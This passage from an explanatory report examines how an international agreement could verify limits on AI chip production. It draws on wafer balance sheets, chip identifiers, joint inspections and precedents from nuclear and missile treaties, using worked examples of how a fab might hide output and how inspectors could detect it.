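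People who publish estimates can also have an interest in the result. In June 2025, the Commerce Department used its low estimate of 200,000 chips to show that export controls were working. Six months later, officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. The higher estimate supported the case for letting Nvidia sell the H200 in China, because it implied that Huawei would soon have plenty of its own chips. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make only 600,000. The officials may have meant what Huawei's suppliers could make in principle, but one year's growth isn't enough to explain a change from 200,000 to several million. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in high estimates of Huawei's output, but The Wire China found that even Nvidia's own numbers put Huawei far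 behind Nvidia.

Governments can also pressure the people who do the measuring. Adamson and colleagues cite a South China Morning Post report that Beijing had targeted a consultancy known for its teardowns of Huawei chips. If laboratories lose Chinese customers or access to samples, there will be less public evidence about who made the dies, at a time when that evidence is becoming more important.

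A chipmaker can benefit from withholding a figure even if nobody is deceived. Suppose SMIC stopped publishing its total capacity, and outsiders' estimates of its advanced capacity became uncertain by a factor of 2 instead of 1.5. With the other errors unchanged, the wafer-based estimate needed to show a breach of the one-million cap would rise from 3.8 million chips to 5.7 million. SMIC could then exceed the cap by more without the estimate showing a breach, unless the agreement treated missing data as a breach in itself.

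## What declarations, inspections and chip identifiers add

The methods described so far do not need the consent of the country being checked. Under an agreement to limit chip production, each country would declare what its fabs had made, and inspectors would check the figures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the first approach unilateral and the second cooperative. Cooperative verification does not depend on trust, because the inspectors assume that the country may lie. It also helps with missing data, because an agreement can make it a violation to refuse cooperation (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

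### Proposals for monitoring production

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of AI far smarter than humans, has published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition. Article VI, which covers chip production, would have monitors track each new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic dies and HBM, through packaging and testing, to its installation in a declared data centre. If the monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could track it.

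The article allows a production cap but does not require one. The coalition's council could limit annual output so that no country built up enough spare capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead. Countries could still replace ageing chips and expand modestly. For example, a country with one million AI chips that each lasted five years would need 200,000 replacements a year. Growth of 5 per cent would add 50,000, for a cap of 250,000.

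Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's consent, because a fab can keep producing for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about 31 Ascend 950s or 20 Ascend 910Cs) would have to be in a declared facility.

In its notes on this article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that monitoring would barely affect other products because inspectors can recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits. Checking for HBM could miss Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses ordinary memory. A definition based on total processing performance, as in the US export rules, would cover it. MIRI suggests banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible, but inspectors would still have to check that fabs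 weren't making them.

In an earlier MIRI survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed a register of production sites, a record of each transfer along the supply chain, and fab inspections that include inventory audits. They thought such inspections were highly feasible and could start in less than a year. They preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, and chip registries and comprehensive production controls as possible in the near term. These judgements concern the technology and do not imply that any government would let inspectors in.

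In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. In China, that estimate would be far above actual output. They also suggest taking sample chips partway through production to check for any features the agreement requires.

Several other proposals focus more on the design of chips than on their number. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions both a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests teardowns to check that new chips are no better than the agreement allows. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) deals with tampering during design and manufacture. It concludes that no single safeguard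 is enough and that the most critical chips should get the strictest checks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of verification, mainly to check what chips are doing:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Production matters in this scheme because a country could run forbidden work on chips it had not declared. Inspectors would therefore follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Harack and colleagues also concentrate on data centres, where they think a few years of serious effort could make rules on computation verifiable. Both groups would use a production count to rule out hidden chips, whereas the agreement in MIRI's draft could also limit production itself.

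### A production balance for one fab

None of these proposals works through a fab's accounts, but the method is simple. Over any period,

wafers in the fab at the start + wafers received = wafers shipped + scrapped + sampled + still in the fab at the end

The table shows one month at an imaginary fab that makes only Ascend 950 dies. The first column is true. In the second, the fab has declared 1,000 good wafers as scrap and secretly shipped them. "Sampled" means wafers that inspectors or engineers took away for testing.

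| | True figures | False declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the fab at the start | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Total to account for** | **50,000** | **50,000** |
| Shipped | 9,200 | 8,200 |
| Scrapped | 500 | 1,500 |
| Sampled | 50 | 50 |
| Still in the fab at the end | 40,250 | 40,250 |
| **Total accounted for** | **50,000** | **50,000** |

Both columns add up, so an inspector who only checked the arithmetic would miss the fraud. The hidden wafers would make 20,000 chips a month, or 240,000 a year, assuming 50 working dies per wafer, two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80 per cent. That would almost double the production of a country with a cap of 250,000 chips a year.

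The inspector can catch this by examining the scrap. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 1,500 of them should weigh 192 kg, even in pieces, but the real scrap would weigh 64 kg. The fab might make up the difference with blank wafers, so the inspector should also look for printed circuits and read the serial numbers that fabs engrave on wafers. These checks work only if the fab has to keep its scrap until someone has checked it. Under a similar rule in MIRI's draft, finished chips count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

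A second balance compares the dies made at the fab with those received at the packaging plant. The fab's 9,200 wafers hold 460,000 working dies, enough to assemble 230,000 chips, of which 184,000 work. If the fab declares only 8,200 wafers, the plant should receive 410,000 dies. The plant's records will expose the fraud if they show 460,000, but they won't if the plant is also lying or the extra dies go somewhere else. The plant could also overstate how many chips fail, so inspectors need to count the failed chips.

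Understating yield would hide even more chips. Suppose the fab declares every wafer correctly but reports 43 working dies on each instead of 50, a yield of 30 per cent instead of 35. The wafer balance would show no discrepancy, but 64,400 working dies a month would be missing from the accounts, enough for about 26,000 chips. To catch this, inspectors could pick finished wafers without warning and watch the fab test them. Twenty wafers hold 2,860 dies. If the dies failed independently, the measured yield would usually be within two percentage points of the true one, so inspectors could detect a five-point understatement. Real defects cluster and some wafers are much worse than others, so inspectors would need a larger sample.

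The fab could instead claim that the missing wafers were still in process. If 1,000 went missing each month, the declared stock of wafers in process would grow from about 40,000 to 52,000 in a year. With 10,000 wafers started each month, that would mean the average wafer's time in the fab had risen from four months to more than five. A physical count of the wafers in the fab would show whether the claim was true.

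Wafers that enter and leave secretly do not appear in the balance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests fitting instruments to the chipmaking machines or their power supply, monitoring the fab's purchases, and watching what leaves the site. If each wafer needed 40 immersion passes, an extra 1,000 wafers a month would raise the count on the scanners from 400,000 passes to 440,000. The fab might attribute the difference to repeated exposures, so inspectors would have to compare the count with the fab's repair and rework records.

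Ansari compares chip registries to the accounts that countries keep of their nuclear material. Wafers are easier to track in one way, because inspectors can count them, but have to measure nuclear powders and liquids with some error. But fabs use many test wafers, which they often clean and reuse. The accounts would have to include these test wafers, or a fab could print AI dies on them undetected.

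### Chip identifiers

An electronic chip identifier, or ECID, is a number that a fab writes permanently into a die by blowing fuses. It usually records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Anyone with access to the circuit board's test pins can read it with a standard adapter, without opening the package. A forger can corrupt the number by blowing more fuses but cannot restore blown ones, so changing it to a chosen value would mean rebuilding part of the circuit.

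Identifiers would make the scrap fraud easier to detect. In the example, about 11 per cent of the dies that left the fab came from wafers it had declared as scrap. If those dies were mixed with the others, an inspector who read the identifiers on 26 dies from randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from a scrapped wafer. A careful cheat would keep the hidden chips away from declared data centres, and identifiers would then help only after someone had found those chips.

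The check depends on an honest list of identifiers. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, worries that an insider could help smugglers by altering TSMC's records, and proposes a way to make changes visible. Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a list of the identifiers on its chips, because it is standard practice to use them, but does not cite any confirmation from the company. The proposal works as follows:

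1. TSMC puts each record through a hash function, which turns it into a number of fixed length. Changing a single character in the record produces a completely different number.
2. It combines the numbers in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one number is left.
3. It publishes that last number and keeps the records secret. Whenever it adds a batch of chips, it publishes a new number.

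This structure is called a Merkle tree. With about a million chips on the list, TSMC could prove that a particular chip was on it by revealing that chip's record and 20 of the intermediate numbers. An inspector could then use these to recalculate the published number. If anyone had changed or deleted a record since publication, the full list would no longer produce that number.

The published number would not show where a chip went or who owns it now, as Cankaya acknowledges. It also would not show how many chips TSMC had made, because it has the same length for a thousand records as for ten million. Inspectors would have to see the whole list to count the chips.

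The list could also have been false from the start. Cankaya calls this scenario contrived, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before any government had much reason to want them. That argument is good for chips TSMC has already made, but much weaker for production under a future cap, when a fab would have an obvious reason to leave chips off the list. It is also much weaker for SMIC, which shipped 7 nm chips for about a year before outsiders found out. New identifiers would therefore need checking against the production balance. If a fab ships 460,000 working dies in a month, its list should grow by 460,000.

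### Secrecy, hidden fabs and distrust

Chipmakers closely guard their yields, process details and customers' designs. Cankaya cites an August 2025 case in which Taiwanese authorities detained three people for allegedly stealing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. A foreign inspector with a camera could steal secrets the same way.

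Inspectors can check much of the production balance with little access to a fab's secrets. They can count wafers without seeing how the fab processes them, and they can watch the fab's own staff run the yield tests. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors get only the access they need to establish compliance, while Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verifiers and data-sharing methods that keep details private. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

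Yield is harder to keep confidential, because inspectors need it to match wafers to chips. The United States could also use yield figures to judge how well its equipment controls were working, which would give China good reason to keep them secret while those controls were in force. An agreement on production might therefore have to relax the controls somewhat.

Inspecting declared fabs would not rule out secret ones, a problem nuclear inspectors have also faced. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive international safeguards. Countries that cheated built secret sites instead, and the early inspection system repeatedly failed to find them because it concentrated on declared facilities. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, but inspectors still learned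 of most secret sites from national intelligence agencies.

A cheating country will usually choose the method least likely to be detected. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore argue that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 99 per cent chance of catching false scrap figures but a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret fab. The country would build the fab, and its chance of being caught would be 30 per cent, however much the scrap check improved. Baker suggests looking for secret fabs through satellite images and suppliers' sales, then inspecting suspicious sites at short notice ("challenge inspections").

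Governments may also distrust records kept in a rival's territory or by a rival's partner. China might suspect TSMC of hiding chips for American customers, while the United States might suspect SMIC of doing so for Huawei. Cankaya's published fingerprint could show both governments that nobody had altered the records later, but they would still need evidence that the original entries were true.

Joint inspections could provide some of that evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a strict version for making special security chips. International overseers would watch the fab through cameras, and its machines could be locked to one design until an overseer approved another. Laboratories would photograph finished chips in detail, and outside researchers would attack random samples. To slip in a compromised chip, a government would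 have to tamper with several machines unnoticed and rig the sampling or the tests. Such controls would be much more disruptive at an ordinary fab, which makes many designs for many customers.

Taiwan's status adds a diplomatic problem, because China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

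### Watching missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but a Soviet factory in Votkinsk went on making a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent watch at the factory's gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile and X-ray some of them. This let each country check the other's output without seeing inside its factory.

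Chips are much easier to smuggle past a gate than missiles. A standard box of 25 wafers would fit in the boot of a car. At 50 working dies per wafer, the box would hold enough dies for 625 Ascend 950s before packaging losses. Gate inspectors at a fab would have to check parcels as well as lorries, and compare each box with the fab's shipping records.

The treaty also shows the danger of ending inspections too early. The right to inspect expired in 2001, after thirteen years. Russia later developed a missile that broke the treaty, and according to Baker, the United States did not accuse Russia until about five years after development began. US officials reportedly said that five years after the accusation, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The violation was small by Cold War standards, but a similar delay under a chip cap could last longer than one generation of AI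 chips.

### Calibrating estimates together

The United States and the Soviet Union also argued for years over a quantity that each could measure only from a distance. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet explosions from the seismic waves they produced, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

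The constant *a* depends on the rock that the waves pass through. Hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of their energy than the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the Nevada formula overestimates the yield of explosions in Kazakhstan. If *b* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.3 too low, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5. A 150-kiloton test would then be estimated at about 380 kilotons.

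President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, although, as Baker notes, neither country had yet ratified the treaty. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions from close by. The scientists could then compare the yield with the explosion's seismic waves and correct the formula for each site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

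A similar exercise could improve estimates of chip production. Suppose inspectors count the wafers at a fab for two months while a meter records its electricity use. The fab makes 20,000 wafers and uses 36 million kilowatt-hours in the first month, then makes 10,000 and uses 27 million in the second. Each wafer therefore needs 900 kilowatt-hours, and the fab uses another 18 million a month however many wafers it makes. If it later uses 22.5 million kilowatt-hours in a month, it has probably made about 5,000 wafers. An analyst who had only the first month's data and assumed 1,800 kilowatt-hours per wafer would have estimated 12,500.

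The calibration would last only as long as the fab kept the same process and equipment. A new process with more passes per wafer would need another period of inspection to recalibrate, much as a nuclear test site with different rock would need its own formula for estimating the size of an explosion from seismic readings.

### Testing declarations with public indicators

Public indicators would still be useful under an agreement, because many of them come from companies and customs offices outside the declaring country. Analysts would also have an easier task, because they could look for anything that contradicts the declared figures instead of estimating total output.

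A false declaration has to be consistent with many records. To hide 240,000 Ascend 950DTs a year, a country would have to conceal 12,000 wafers and the scanner time used to expose them. It would also need 1.2 million HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses. By the rough calculation used earlier, that is almost as many as Huawei can expect from Chinese suppliers in 2026. Memory makers' accounts and customs data on imported stacks might therefore reveal the deception even if the fab's own records showed no discrepancies. Huawei could avoid this check by using ordinary memory instead of HBM.

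Photoresist purchases can also be checked against a fab's declared output. If each exposure needs two millilitres, an illustrative amount, a fab that declares 10,000 wafers a month at 40 immersion passes each should need about 800 litres a month. Suppose Japanese suppliers' records show that it bought 1,200 litres every month for a year, enough for 15,000 wafers a month. The fab might be wasting photoresist, storing it or passing it to another plant, so the purchases alone would not prove a breach. They would justify a challenge inspection, starting with the chemical store and the scanners' exposure logs.
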